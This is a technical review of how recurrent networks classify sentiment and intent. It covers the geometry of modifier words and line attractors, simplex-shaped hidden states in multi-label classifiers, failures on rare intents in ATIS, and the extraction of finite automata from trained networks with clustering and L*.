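With one term, the formula captures 83% of the variation in the GRU's input Jacobian across the modifier words; with two it captures 96%, and with three, 98%. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the directions and matrices to the Jacobians of the same words, so the percentages measure how compactly the formula describes those Jacobians. Predicting the Jacobian after a combination such as "not very" would be a harder test.

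### Removing the modifier directions

To check that the GRU uses these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed three of them from the hidden state at every token. Normally, the network gives clearly different scores to "This movie is awesome. I like it.", to a version with "extremely" and "definitely", and to one with "not" and "don't". With the directions removed, the three scores were nearly the same, though the plain version still scored positive. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by roughly 4 points, about as much as when the words are in random order. Removing three random directions made almost no difference.

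This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it links the geometry to the network's predictions on real reviews. With these directions removed, the GRU does worse than the bag-of-words model, as it does on shuffled reviews. This may be because a bag-of-words model adjusts its word weights to make up for ignoring "not", while the GRU learned its response to each word together with its handling of modifiers. The removed directions could also carry other information, which the comparison with random directions can't rule out.

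The experiment also tests only whether the directions are necessary. A test of whether they are sufficient would feed the network a neutral word, move the state to where "not" normally takes it, and check whether a following "bad" raises the logit.

### First and last words

The GRU's trained initial state $h_0$ was far from the line attractor. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that its barcode resembled that of "extremely". The first words of a review therefore have more effect, as if they followed an intensifier.

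Removing the two main modifier components from $h_0$, with the rest of the network unchanged, lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points (68 reviews) and training accuracy by 0.23 points (1,150 reviews). Removing two random directions had no effect.

The last words also count for more, but for a different reason. A valence word moves the readout strongly at first, and part of this shift fades over about 50 tokens. When a word is near the end, the text finishes before the shift has faded. Two modes of the recurrent Jacobian, with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens, cause most of the effect. No modifier is involved, so a network with a linear update could do the same by giving each word's contribution a lasting part and a fading part.

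Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 padding tokens to every review to make the fading part disappear. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points, a net loss of 20 reviews, and training accuracy fell by 0.2 points, or about 1,000 reviews. Chance could easily produce the test result if the padding changed the outcome for more than 100 test reviews, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The drop in training accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the emphasis helps on new reviews.

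### A bag-of-words model with context

The bilinear model suggests a simple classifier that needs no recurrent network. Each word has an ordinary weight $\beta$ and a second weight $\beta^{\text{mod}}$, which applies only after a modifier. If modifier $k$ occurred $s_k$ tokens earlier, the current word contributes

$$\beta + \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-s_k/\tau_k}\Big)\,\beta^{\text{mod}}$$

where training sets a strength $\alpha_k$ and a time constant $\tau_k$ for each of 400 modifiers. Suppose "good" has the weights 1 and −2, and "not" has a strength of 1 and a time constant of 4.3. Directly after "not", "good" contributes −0.59. With one neutral word in between it contributes −0.26, with two about 0, and with three +0.21.

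Two artificial tokens, marking the beginning and end of the review, also act as modifiers. The end token modifies the words before it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained versions with and without each part. The simpler versions have no $\beta^{\text{mod}}$, and a modifier scales a word's ordinary weight instead.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end, scaling only | 93.99% | 89.57% |
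| With start and end, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers, scaling only | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With both, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |

On Yelp, the full model closes about 91% of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU. Modifiers alone close 81% and position alone 35%, so their contributions overlap. Once the model has modifiers, position adds only 0.23 points. The separate weights help more, which suggests that "not" does not simply multiply every word's value by the same factor.

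The paper describes three sets of modifier weights, one for each term of the bilinear model. But in the printed formula each modifier has only one strength and one time constant, so the three sets always appear as a sum and could be replaced by a single set. If the code follows the formula, the model can't represent "zero" as affecting mainly "stars" and "not" as affecting mainly "good". The GRU's two components allow this difference.

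### What the recovered accuracy can show

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained the simple model on the true labels rather than on the GRU's outputs. Its error rate on Yelp is 4.37%, so it could disagree with the GRU on anywhere from 0.21% to 8.53% of the test reviews (about 84 to 3,400), depending on how many errors they share. The recovered accuracy shows that modifiers and position are enough to classify Yelp reviews about as well as the GRU does, but it is much weaker evidence that the GRU works the same way.

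On IMDB, the GRU beats the bag-of-words model by only 0.16 points, while the full model beats it by 1.28. The full model therefore recovers 800% of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU. Measured against the LSTM, which reaches 91.59%, it recovers 60%. The share of the gap recovered is meaningful only when the gap is large, and even then it compares accuracies, not mechanisms.

A classifier with a different mechanism does just as well on Yelp. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes fastText, a model that averages word vectors and applies a linear classifier to the result. It reached 93.8% accuracy with single words and 95.7% with pairs of neighbouring words added as features. The paper also lists 95.6% for an older linear model based on short word sequences. The data come from the same Yelp collection, although the test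 sets may differ slightly.

These models give "not good" its own vector or weight and have no marker that fades over several tokens. From accuracy alone, we could equally conclude that the GRU has memorised a list of phrases. We could separate the two explanations by testing the GRU on pairs that never occurred in training, because the bilinear model predicts how "not" will affect any valence word, while a list has no entry for a new pair. We should also train the simple model on the GRU's outputs and check how closely it matches the GRU on the reviews where the GRU and the plain bag-of-words model disagree.

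### Later analyses of the same question

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, approximate the update the other way round. They keep the current word exactly as it is and linearize in the previous state, around zero:

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

Here $g(x_t)$ is the state the word would produce at the start of a text, and the matrix $A(x_t)$ describes how the word transforms the previous state. Applying the approximation repeatedly turns the hidden state into a sum with one term for every sequence of words that ends at the current token. After "not good", the terms are $g(\text{good})$ for the word and $A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$ for the phrase. In the toy network, they contribute +1 and −2 to the score, which gives the correct total of −1. The approximation is exact in this network because the update for a given word is linear in the state.

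Sun and Lu trained networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and calculated the phrase term for "not" paired with 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives. In the GRU and the LSTM, this term usually had the opposite sign to the adjective's own term. A simplified model based on the plain network failed on negative adjectives. This fits Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's finding that their plain network had no clear modifier subspace, which they attribute to the difficulty of training it.

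When Sun and Lu used labels with five degrees of sentiment, all their models captured "very" much worse than "not". They suspect this is because "very" is rarer in the training data, where it occurs 1,729 times and "not" occurs 4,601 times. The models did better once the classifier used the average of all the states, but even then "not" tended to weaken adjectives rather than fully reverse them. How well a network handles a modifier may therefore depend a lot on the training data and on which states the classifier receives.

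The approximation can't replace the trained network. Its error at a single step was 15 to 22% for the GRU and 33 to 47% for the LSTM, depending on the strength of weight decay in training, and these errors can build up. Sun and Lu also trained the simplified GRU from scratch, and it reached 89.6% on IMDB, compared with 87.2% for their ordinary GRU. As with the extended bag-of-words model, this shows that the simpler mechanism is enough for the task, but it doesn't show that the GRU uses it.

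Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, object that fixed-point methods describe the network only locally. They fitted a single matrix that predicts each hidden state of a GRU trained on IMDB reviews from the previous one. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had a magnitude above 0.99, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues had described one dominant mode. Two of the four modes seemed to follow positive words and the other two negative words. Another eigenvector highlighted phrases such as "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok".

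The highlighted phrases are consistent with negators and intensifiers sharing a direction, but they are selected examples, with no test of whether the direction affects the output. The matrix also does not depend on which word comes next, so it can't represent a word whose effect depends on the state. The four slow modes may partly result from how the data were prepared, because Naiman and Azencot padded every review to 1,000 tokens. Fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews have more than 800 words, so much of the fit describes the network's behavior on padding.

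### Sarcasm, contrast and reading backwards

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected 836 sentences that a bag-of-words model, a bidirectional LSTM and two pretrained language models all misclassified. They labelled 97 of these for negation, 79 for intensifiers, 58 for sarcasm or irony and 185 for mixed sentiment. A sentence could have several labels.

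Barnes and colleagues compared 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly classified sentences with negation. The distance from the negator to the sentiment word was almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.7 tokens, so the main problem is probably not that the negator's effect fades too soon. The sentiment word was outside the scope of the negation, and so unaffected by it, in 80% of the correct sentences but only 25% of the incorrect ones. They infer that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. The Yelp GRU does respond to "not", but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo didn't test whether it responds differently to relevant and irrelevant uses. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) points out that the effect of a negator depends on the negator itself and on the syntax and meaning of the text it modifies. Barcodes, however, measure only the effect on single words.

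Sarcasm often has no modifier word. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) reports that an LSTM, a convolutional network and a support vector machine all classified a sarcastic "Awesome" in a customer-service message as praise. More training on phrases may not help much with sarcasm. When Barnes and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on labelled phrases as well as sentences, its accuracy on the difficult sentences with negation rose from 23.9% to 38.6%, but its accuracy on those with sarcasm and irony fell from 20.8% to 18.8%.

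Nearly a third of the sentences with mixed sentiment contain a "but" clause. In "The food was great, but we waited two hours and left", a network might reduce the score it has built up when it processes "but". The search for modifier words could miss this, because it measures only how a word changes the processing of later words. If "but" halves the stored score and leaves the input Jacobian unchanged, its norm is zero and its barcode is blank. Sun and Lu did not examine this case, but the effect would appear in their matrix $A(\text{but})$ as a factor of about 0.5 along the line attractor.

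Maheswaranathan and Sussillo analysed only networks that read forwards. They predict that the backward half of a bidirectional network will contain modifiers that act on the text before them, such as the ending "-less" in "soulless". This prediction still seems untested. Barnes and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM but looked only at its errors, and Sun and Lu used bidirectional networks only to label names in text.

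## Classifiers with many labels or unbalanced data

A sentiment classifier with two labels can use a single running score, because evidence for one label is evidence against the other. Classifying news topics, star ratings or requests to a voice assistant involves more labels, so the network may need several scores. Aitken and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs on such tasks, using real and artificial texts, and searched for slow points at zero input. As in the sentiment studies, the slow points formed a simple shape near the states the network visits. The number of dimensions of this shape depended mainly on how the labels relate to each other.

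### Three labels in two dimensions

Suppose a network sorts news into world, sports and business by counting words typical of each. An article with four world words, one sports word and one business word has the counts (4, 1, 1). If the counts serve as logits, "world" gets a probability of 91%. An article with the counts (5, 2, 2) gets the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The network can therefore subtract the average from each count without changing its predictions. Both articles then have the values (2, −1, −1).

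The three numbers now always add up to 0, so any two determine the third, and all possible states lie in a plane. A world word moves the state by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and sports and business words do the same with the 2/3 in their own positions. The steps are equally long and point 120 degrees apart, so one word of each kind brings the state back to where it started. The final states of texts of a fixed length fill an equilateral triangle, and texts that contain only one kind of word end at its corners.

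By the same argument, $N$ exclusive labels need $N-1$ numbers. The matching shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two labels, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. The line attractor of a sentiment classifier is the two-label case.

The trained networks fit this description well. On artificial texts with three labels, two dimensions held more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states. These states filled a triangle, and the readout vectors pointed to its corners. The hidden states of a GRU trained on three categories of AG News, a collection of news summaries, formed a less regular triangle. The word "football" moved the state towards the sports corner, while most words hardly moved it. An LSTM on the same task had two modes that lasted about as long as an article, and its other modes faded within a few tokens.

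With up to ten labels in the artificial language, $N-1$ dimensions held over 95% of the variance. But the real texts with unordered, exclusive labels had only three or four, so only artificial data support the rule for larger numbers. UGRNNs trained on AG News, which has four labels, were an exception to the rule and seemed always to learn a flat square instead of a tetrahedron.

### Ratings and independent labels

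The five star ratings are mutually exclusive labels too, so they could need up to four dimensions. But in a GRU trained on Yelp ratings, two dimensions accounted for more than 98% of the variance. Aitken and colleagues interpret these as sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or mild).

They built an artificial language to match. In it, "good" has a sentiment of 1 and an intensity of −½, while "awesome" has a sentiment of 2 and an intensity of 1. Two uses of "good" add up to (2, −1), which their rule labels as four stars. One "awesome" has the same total sentiment but gives (2, 1), which the rule labels as five stars. "Okay" has the values (0, −2), so it counts as evidence for three stars and not merely as a lack of evidence. A simpler language with only a sentiment score matched the Yelp networks less well.

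Networks trained only on one-, three- and five-star reviews also had a plane of slow points. Three unordered labels would need two dimensions as well, so only the networks trained on all five ratings show an effect of order.

Labels that don't exclude each other need more dimensions. Suppose an article can have several topics and gets a topic's label if it contains at least two words for that topic. The counts (4, 1, 1) then give only "world", while (5, 2, 2) give all three labels. The differences between the counts are the same in both cases, so the network has to keep track of the counts themselves, which takes $N$ numbers for $N$ labels. The states can fill a square for two labels, a cube for three and a hypercube for more.

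The artificial data produced both the square and the cube. For real text, Aitken and colleagues used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with emotion labels. They first tested "admiration" and "approval", resampling the comments to make every combination of labels equally common, and the slow points covered two dimensions instead of a line. With three emotions, the slow points were still largely two-dimensional, which they suspect is because few comments have more than one label. The results on real text therefore support the hypercube only for two labels.

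### Predicting the shape from word counts

Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from the training data with latent semantic analysis. We make a table of how often each word occurs in texts with each label, so every word has a profile with one number per label. A singular value decomposition then finds the smallest set of basic profiles that reproduces most of the table. We should subtract each word's average count first, since otherwise the largest basic profile would mostly separate common words from rare ones.

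For star ratings, a simplified example uses two profiles, "tilt", (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), and "bend", (2, −1, −2, −1, 2). Bend minus tilt gives (4, 0, −2, −2, 0), the profile of a word like "horrible" that is typical of one-star reviews. Tilt plus bend gives (0, −2, −2, 0, 4), the profile of a word like "amazing", and bend with its sign reversed gives the profile of a word like "okay". If every word's profile is a mixture of tilt and bend, the network needs only two running totals. In both the real ratings data and the networks, two directions explained more than 95% of the variance.

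The prediction is less impressive for unordered labels, because after the subtraction a table with three labels can't have more than two directions, whatever the words are. The prediction's success on five ratings is better evidence, since four directions were possible there.

The shape depends on regularization as well as the data. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on reviews rated from one to five stars, with a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights $\theta$. As they raised $\lambda$, the plane collapsed to a line and then to a point, and accuracy dropped sharply each time. In a network with a line, each rating has its own section of the line. A network with a point has no mode that lasts for a whole review, yet it still classifies better than chance, and they don't know how.

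As the penalty increased, the networks lost their sensitivity to word order before any of these changes. With the weakest penalties, they beat a bag-of-words model and lost accuracy on shuffled reviews. Their slow points extended beyond two dimensions, although the two main dimensions still nearly separated the ratings. The clean planes in the paper's main figures come from more strongly regularized networks, so they show the counting part of the computation better than the use of context.

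On four AG News categories, a strong penalty flattened the tetrahedron to a square, in which evidence for opposite corners cancels out. If sports and business lie at opposite corners, an article with two sports words, two business words and one world word ends up at the world corner, although it has less evidence for "world" than for either of the others.

Placing two labels opposite each other does little harm if texts rarely contain strong evidence for both. In 26 of 30 networks, sports was opposite business, and in the other four it was opposite science and technology. Aitken and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words model and correlated its word weights for each pair of labels. The correlation was −0.81 for sports and business and −0.61 for sports and science. If the pairings were random, sports would have been opposite world in about ten of the 30 networks, but it never was. This is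 stronger evidence that word statistics influence the arrangement than the number of dimensions is.

### Seven intents in four or five dimensions

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo tested the rule on intent detection, the task of working out what a user wants. The SNIPS dataset contains 14,484 requests to a voice assistant, spread almost evenly over seven intents, so the simplex rule predicts six dimensions. Their 2026 paper shows networks with 20 units and embeddings of 10 numbers. Of these, the GRU and the plain network needed only four dimensions to reach 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five.

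The number of dimensions also varied with the sizes of the embedding and hidden layers. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues (2024) report that for every embedding size they tried, at least one hidden size gave fewer than six dimensions without a loss of accuracy. These networks were all trained on the same dataset, so its word counts alone can't determine the number.

Seven labels can be separated in two dimensions rather than six, because seven readout vectors spaced evenly around a circle would give each label its own sector of the plane. Such a network couldn't keep all the differences between counts, but a request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark" may contain hardly any conflicting evidence. The final states on SNIPS formed seven compact clusters, all at similar distances from the initial state, so short, clear requests could explain the difference.

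Small layers are another possible cause. The SNIPS networks had 10 to 20 units and the AG News GRU had 256. Six dimensions would fit into either, but training may favour a more compact solution when there are few units.

The measure may also miss a dimension. Suppose six directions hold 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4% of the variance. The 95% threshold counts five of them. The participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, gives 3.8. But the smallest direction might be the only one that separates two intents. Aitken and colleagues compared several measures on artificial data and chose these two because they best matched the predicted $N-1$, so their agreement with that prediction is somewhat less convincing.

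Regularization seems a less likely explanation. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues added no penalty for SNIPS, and a weaker penalty should lead to more dimensions, not fewer. But they stopped training early, which may have a similar effect.

To separate these explanations, we could start from the artificial language with seven labels, where networks with 128 units use about six dimensions. We would then make one change at a time, shrinking the network to 16 units, shortening the phrases to seven words or stopping training early, and repeat each with ten seeds. We could also compare text lengths on seven of the 14 categories in DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia abstracts that average 56 words, by training on whole abstracts and on their first seven words. To test the measure, we could project the final SNIPS states onto four, five and six components and classify them again. If the sixth component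 improved accuracy, the threshold would have missed something the network uses.

### Isolated points or a continuous shape

The SNIPS networks also differ from a simplex in having isolated fixed points. The GRU with 16 units had three stable points and four saddle points, and one with 10 units had five stable points and seven saddle points. The saddle points lie between stable points. Although SNIPS has seven labels, none of the networks shown had more than five stable points.

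These findings may be compatible with a continuous shape. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) studies models from neuroscience that store a value in a continuum of fixed points. Almost any small change to the weights destroys the continuum. In the paper's example of a line attractor, the change leaves either one stable point or two stable points with a saddle point between them. But the line survives as a path along which the state drifts slowly, and it still attracts nearby states. The paper explains this with a theorem by Fenichel, which guarantees it for small enough changes if states move towards the original continuum quickly enough. A trained network is therefore unlikely to have an exact line or triangle of fixed points, and the important measure is how far the state drifts while the network processes a text.

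Aitken and colleagues measured this drift in the GRU that sorts news into three categories. Everywhere in its triangle, the state moved by less than about 0.003 per token, or 0.1 over a summary of average length. It moved slowest near the corners. The SNIPS search kept only points where the state moved by less than 0.00014 per token, so the same search on the news network might find a few points near the corners and miss the rest of the triangle.

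The drift in the SNIPS networks has not yet been measured in the same way. If the GRU with 16 units eventually settles at one of its three stable points, it can hold at most three of the seven intents indefinitely. It can then predict the others only if the request ends before the state drifts too far. Adding empty padding tokens to the requests would show how long those predictions last.

### Rare intents

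Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues then trained a GRU with 64 units on ATIS, a set of requests for flight information in which 73.7% of the examples have the intent label "flight". They analysed the 16 intents that occur in both the training and test data. The network classified 93.7% of the test requests correctly. Its F1 score was 0.97 for "flight" and 0 for "meal", which had only six training examples.

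According to the paper's recall figures, the network was right on 777 of 787 test requests for the five most common intents, but on only 55 of 101 for the other eleven. A classifier that always chose "flight" would reach 71% accuracy.

To explain the failures, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues use two measures of the final hidden states. They measure cluster separation with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a state's average distance to other states with the same true label and $b$ its average distance to those of the nearest other label, the score is

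$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, a state scores 0.6. With $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, it scores −0.2 because it is closer to another intent than to its own. An intent's separation is the average score of its states. Readout alignment is the cosine between an intent's readout vector and the average of its final states. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The table lists ten of the intents:

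| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| airfare | 423 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| flight time | 54 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| flight and airfare | 21 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| airport | 20 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
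| distance | 20 | 10 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe four patterns. Common intents such as "flight" and "airfare" score well on every measure ("convergent high performance"). "Meal" and "distance" score badly on every measure because their states mix with those of other intents ("geometric collapse"). "Flight number" has a fairly distinct cluster, but its readout vector points in a different direction ("alignment failure"). "Aircraft" and "airport" have poorly separated clusters but well-aligned readout vectors, and the network still classifies most of these requests correctly ("alignment-driven classification").

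They also put "flight and airfare" under geometric collapse and describe the F1 scores in that group as near zero, although this label's score is 0.56. The label covers requests that express both intents, so its states probably have to lie near both "flight" and "airfare". Treating the two as independent labels might suit these requests better than a sixteenth exclusive label.

### Whether the two measures explain the failures

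Across all 16 intents, F1 has a correlation of 0.83 with alignment and 0.52 with separation (calculated from the published figures), and 0.71 with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Separation therefore predicts F1 less well than the number of training examples does.

Alignment predicts misclassification better, but partly because the two overlap. If the network moves most "meal" requests to the region for "flight", their average state points towards the readout vector for "flight" and away from the one for "meal". Low alignment then describes the misclassification but doesn't explain why it happens.

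High alignment doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either, because a logit also depends on the length of the readout vector and on the constant $b$. Suppose the final state is (1, 1), a rare label has the readout vector (0.5, 0.5) and a common label has (2, 0). The rare label is perfectly aligned, but its logit is 1, while the common label's is 2. The two measures also don't account for requests that enter the wrong cluster. "Quantity" scores well on both, and the network classified all three of its test requests correctly, but its F1 is only 0.55 because the network also assigned about five other requests to it. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues acknowledge that "quantity" doesn't fit the four patterns.

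Some of the figures are based on very few requests. "Flight time" has only one test example, so $a$ can't be calculated because no other state has the same label. The silhouette score is then set to 0 by convention, so the separation of 0.00 doesn't measure anything about the cluster. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues nevertheless list "flight time" as an intent that succeeds despite poor separation. The result for "meal" is also uncertain, since a network that recognised 40% of such requests would still miss all six about once in 20 tries.

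The ATIS table also describes a single trained network. Another seed might move "flight number" to a different pattern, especially as it had only 12 training examples. *Bias in Intent Detection* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2025) proposes using clustering and alignment to detect bias in classifiers, but a low score for a small group of users could likewise come from the size of the sample or from one training run.

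An easy way to test the claim about "flight number" is to keep the recurrent part of the network fixed and train only a new readout, giving rare intents more weight. If alignment is the problem, the network should recognise more "flight number" requests, while "meal" should improve much less because its states are mixed with those of other intents.

We could test the effect of imbalance itself by removing most of the training examples for one SNIPS intent and keeping its roughly 400 test examples, which are enough to measure both the cluster and the alignment. Repeating this with different intents, amounts of training data and seeds would show which deteriorates first.

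## Extracting a finite automaton from the network

The small GRUs trained on SNIPS had a few isolated stable points instead of a continuous shape. If a network's state keeps to a limited number of regions, we can try to replace the network with a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed list of states and uses its current state and the next token to determine which state to move to. An automaton can classify texts by itself, so we can measure its fidelity to the network.

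### Deterministic and weighted automata

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$ of tokens, a starting state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states and a transition function $\delta$, where $\delta(q, x)$ is the state that follows $q$ after the token $x$. The automaton accepts a text if it is in a state from $F$ after reading the last token. For a sentiment classifier, acceptance can stand for the positive label. An automaton needs only two states to check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. It switches states after each 1 and stays in the same state after each 0.

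A sentiment counter needs far more states. If the toy network with the negation marker has a decay factor of 1 and its score is limited to whole numbers from −20 to 20, the automaton needs one state for each combination of a score and a "negated" flag, which makes 41 × 2 = 82 states. No smaller automaton gives the same labels. For example, scores of 3 and 4 are both positive, but they need separate states because "bad bad bad" reduces them to 0 and 1, and only 1 is positive.

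With a vocabulary of 32,768 words, the transition table for 82 states has about 2.7 million entries. Grouping the words into "good", "bad", "not" and neutral words reduces the table to 328 entries. But in the original network, the effect of "good" can be described in one line, because "good adds 1" holds for every score. The automaton has to list the effect of "good" separately for each state, and its definition doesn't specify that state 3 is next to state 4.

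Tracking more detail requires more states. Scores in steps of 0.1 need 802 states, and two separate scores, as in the news classifier with three labels, need 3,362. The limit of 20 also causes errors. Thirty uses of "good" followed by 25 of "bad" should give +5, but the automaton stops counting at 20 and ends at −5. Rounding can also prevent slow decay. If we restore the factor of 0.9 and round to whole numbers, a score of 3 becomes 2.7 at the next neutral word and rounds back to 3, so neutral words never reduce it.

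A weighted automaton avoids some of this by keeping a row of numbers, one per state, instead of being in a single state. It starts with a row vector $I$, multiplies it by a matrix $E_x$ for each token $x$, and ends with a column vector $F$ that turns the result into an output:

$$I\,E_{x_1} E_{x_2} \cdots E_{x_T}\,F$$

If the matrices can contain any numbers, two states reproduce the one-unit network exactly:

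$$(h_{t-1},\ 1)\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ v(x_t) & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (0.9\,h_{t-1} + v(x_t),\ 1)$$

Adding the negation marker takes only a third number, which is −1 directly after "not" and 1 otherwise. A weighted automaton can therefore hold a graded value without a separate state for each value, although the extraction methods below make little use of this.

### Clustering the hidden states

*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) describes the older of the two main procedures. We run the network on many texts, save the hidden state after every token, and cluster these states with an algorithm such as k-means. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton. For each cluster and token, we record which cluster the network moves to next. We then decide by majority vote which clusters are accepting states,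 and merge states that behave identically.

The number of clusters is hard to choose. Suppose we use three, for positive, zero and negative scores. The word "bad" moves a score of 1 to the zero cluster but leaves a score of 5 in the positive cluster. A deterministic automaton can keep only one of these transitions, so it will be wrong about the other. Using more clusters reduces these conflicts but leaves fewer examples of each transition. Dave and colleagues extract five automata of increasing size from each network and keep the one that does best on validation data.

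Clustering can also group together states that differ in an important way. K-means mainly separates states along the directions in which they vary most, so it may miss a negation marker that accounts for 1% of the variance.

### Learning from queries

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) let the network's behaviour determine the number of states. They use Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L\*, which learns an automaton through two kinds of query.

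A membership query is a request for the label of one string, which we get by running the network on that string. L\* collects the labels in a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings. It treats two beginnings as the same state if they get the same label with every ending tried so far. In the toy network, it treats "the" and "not" as the same state until the table includes the ending "bad".

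Once the table is complete, L\* proposes the smallest automaton that fits it and makes an equivalence query, a request for a string that the automaton gets wrong. Checking every string is impossible, so Weiss and colleagues build a second approximation of the network by dividing its hidden-state space into regions, starting with a single region. They explore the proposed automaton and the regions in parallel, from short strings to longer ones, until the two conflict.

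Suppose "the" and "not" put the network in the same region but the automaton in different states. The automaton has no redundant states, so it must label the two strings differently after some shared ending, such as "bad". The procedure runs the network on "the bad" and "not bad". If the network's label differs from the automaton's for either string, that string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If both labels match, the region was too coarse, and a small classifier splits it in two. The search then starts again.

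Every counterexample is a string that the automaton and the network classify differently, and every state in the final automaton is needed to explain the network's output on some string. The search can still stop too early, when the automaton and the regions agree but are both wrong. In one test, it accepted a two-state automaton for a language that needs five states.

The method also has to try every token from every state. For the 82-state counter with a vocabulary of 32,768 words, the table would have about 2.7 million rows. It would need at least 40 endings, because each ending only separates scores above some threshold from those below it. Filling the table would take more than 100 million runs of the network, for a classifier much simpler than a trained one.

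### Fidelity on formal languages

Most tests use formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The standard benchmark is the seven Tomita languages, one of which is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s without "000". Each can be recognized by an automaton with at most five states. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven from GRUs with 100 units, in under two seconds each.

Harder languages sometimes produced much larger automata than the rules require:

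| Language | States the rules require | States extracted | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rules over three letters (three GRUs with 50 units) | 10 | 11, 11 and 155 | at least 99.8% on average |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 7 | 118 | 100% on training strings |
| Simple JSON lists | 6 | 441 | 100% on training strings |

None of these extractions finished, so the figures describe the automata as they were when time ran out. The networks for digits and JSON lists classified every training and test string correctly, but the search found that the network for digits accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Another network with perfect test accuracy accepted "25.net" as an email address. The extra states describe mistakes the networks make that the test sets missed, so these automata are faithful to the networks but poor descriptions of the intended rules.

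Balanced brackets are a closer parallel to sentiment, because the network has to keep a running count of open brackets. No finite automaton can handle every nesting depth, since each new value of the count needs more states, as with the sentiment counter. L\* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample, up to a depth of eight, while k-means with up to 100 clusters only approximated nesting to depth three.

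Dave and colleagues compared clustering with L\* on 3,600 networks, using ten random seeds. On well-trained networks for the Tomita languages, the two methods produced about equally accurate automata, but those from L\* sometimes had far more states. For one language that needs four states, L\* produced more than 200, while clustering usually stayed below ten. When they stopped training early, or used languages with several kinds of brackets, the accuracy of L\* varied widely between seeds and sometimes fell below chance. They conclude that clustering is more stable.

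That conclusion depends on accuracy that was apparently measured against the true labels, not against the network's outputs. An imperfect network makes mistakes, and a faithful automaton should reproduce them, which may take many states. Clustering with few states could remove those mistakes, and choosing the best of five automata on validation data would favour the one closest to the intended rule. L\* may well be unstable too, since an automaton that scores below chance is unlikely to match a reasonably accurate network. But we need to know how often each automaton agrees with its network to decide how much of the difference is a fault of the method.

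Two newer methods extend the kinds of input or structure an automaton can handle. One, described in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025), labels each transition with a range of numbers instead of a single symbol, so the alphabet can be infinite. It builds a tree from the sequences the network has processed, then merges states that have the same label and similar hidden states. In the paper's corrected results, automata with one to four states agreed completely with networks trained on the Tomita languages and on versions that use real numbers.

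In principle, one such transition could cover all words with similar embeddings, but the user must first divide the inputs into classes. This is easy for the numerical Tomita languages, whose rules only distinguish negative numbers from the rest. For reviews, we would need to know which words belong in the same class as "not" before extracting the automaton, but that is what we want to learn from it. Slimi and colleagues leave real-world tasks to future work.

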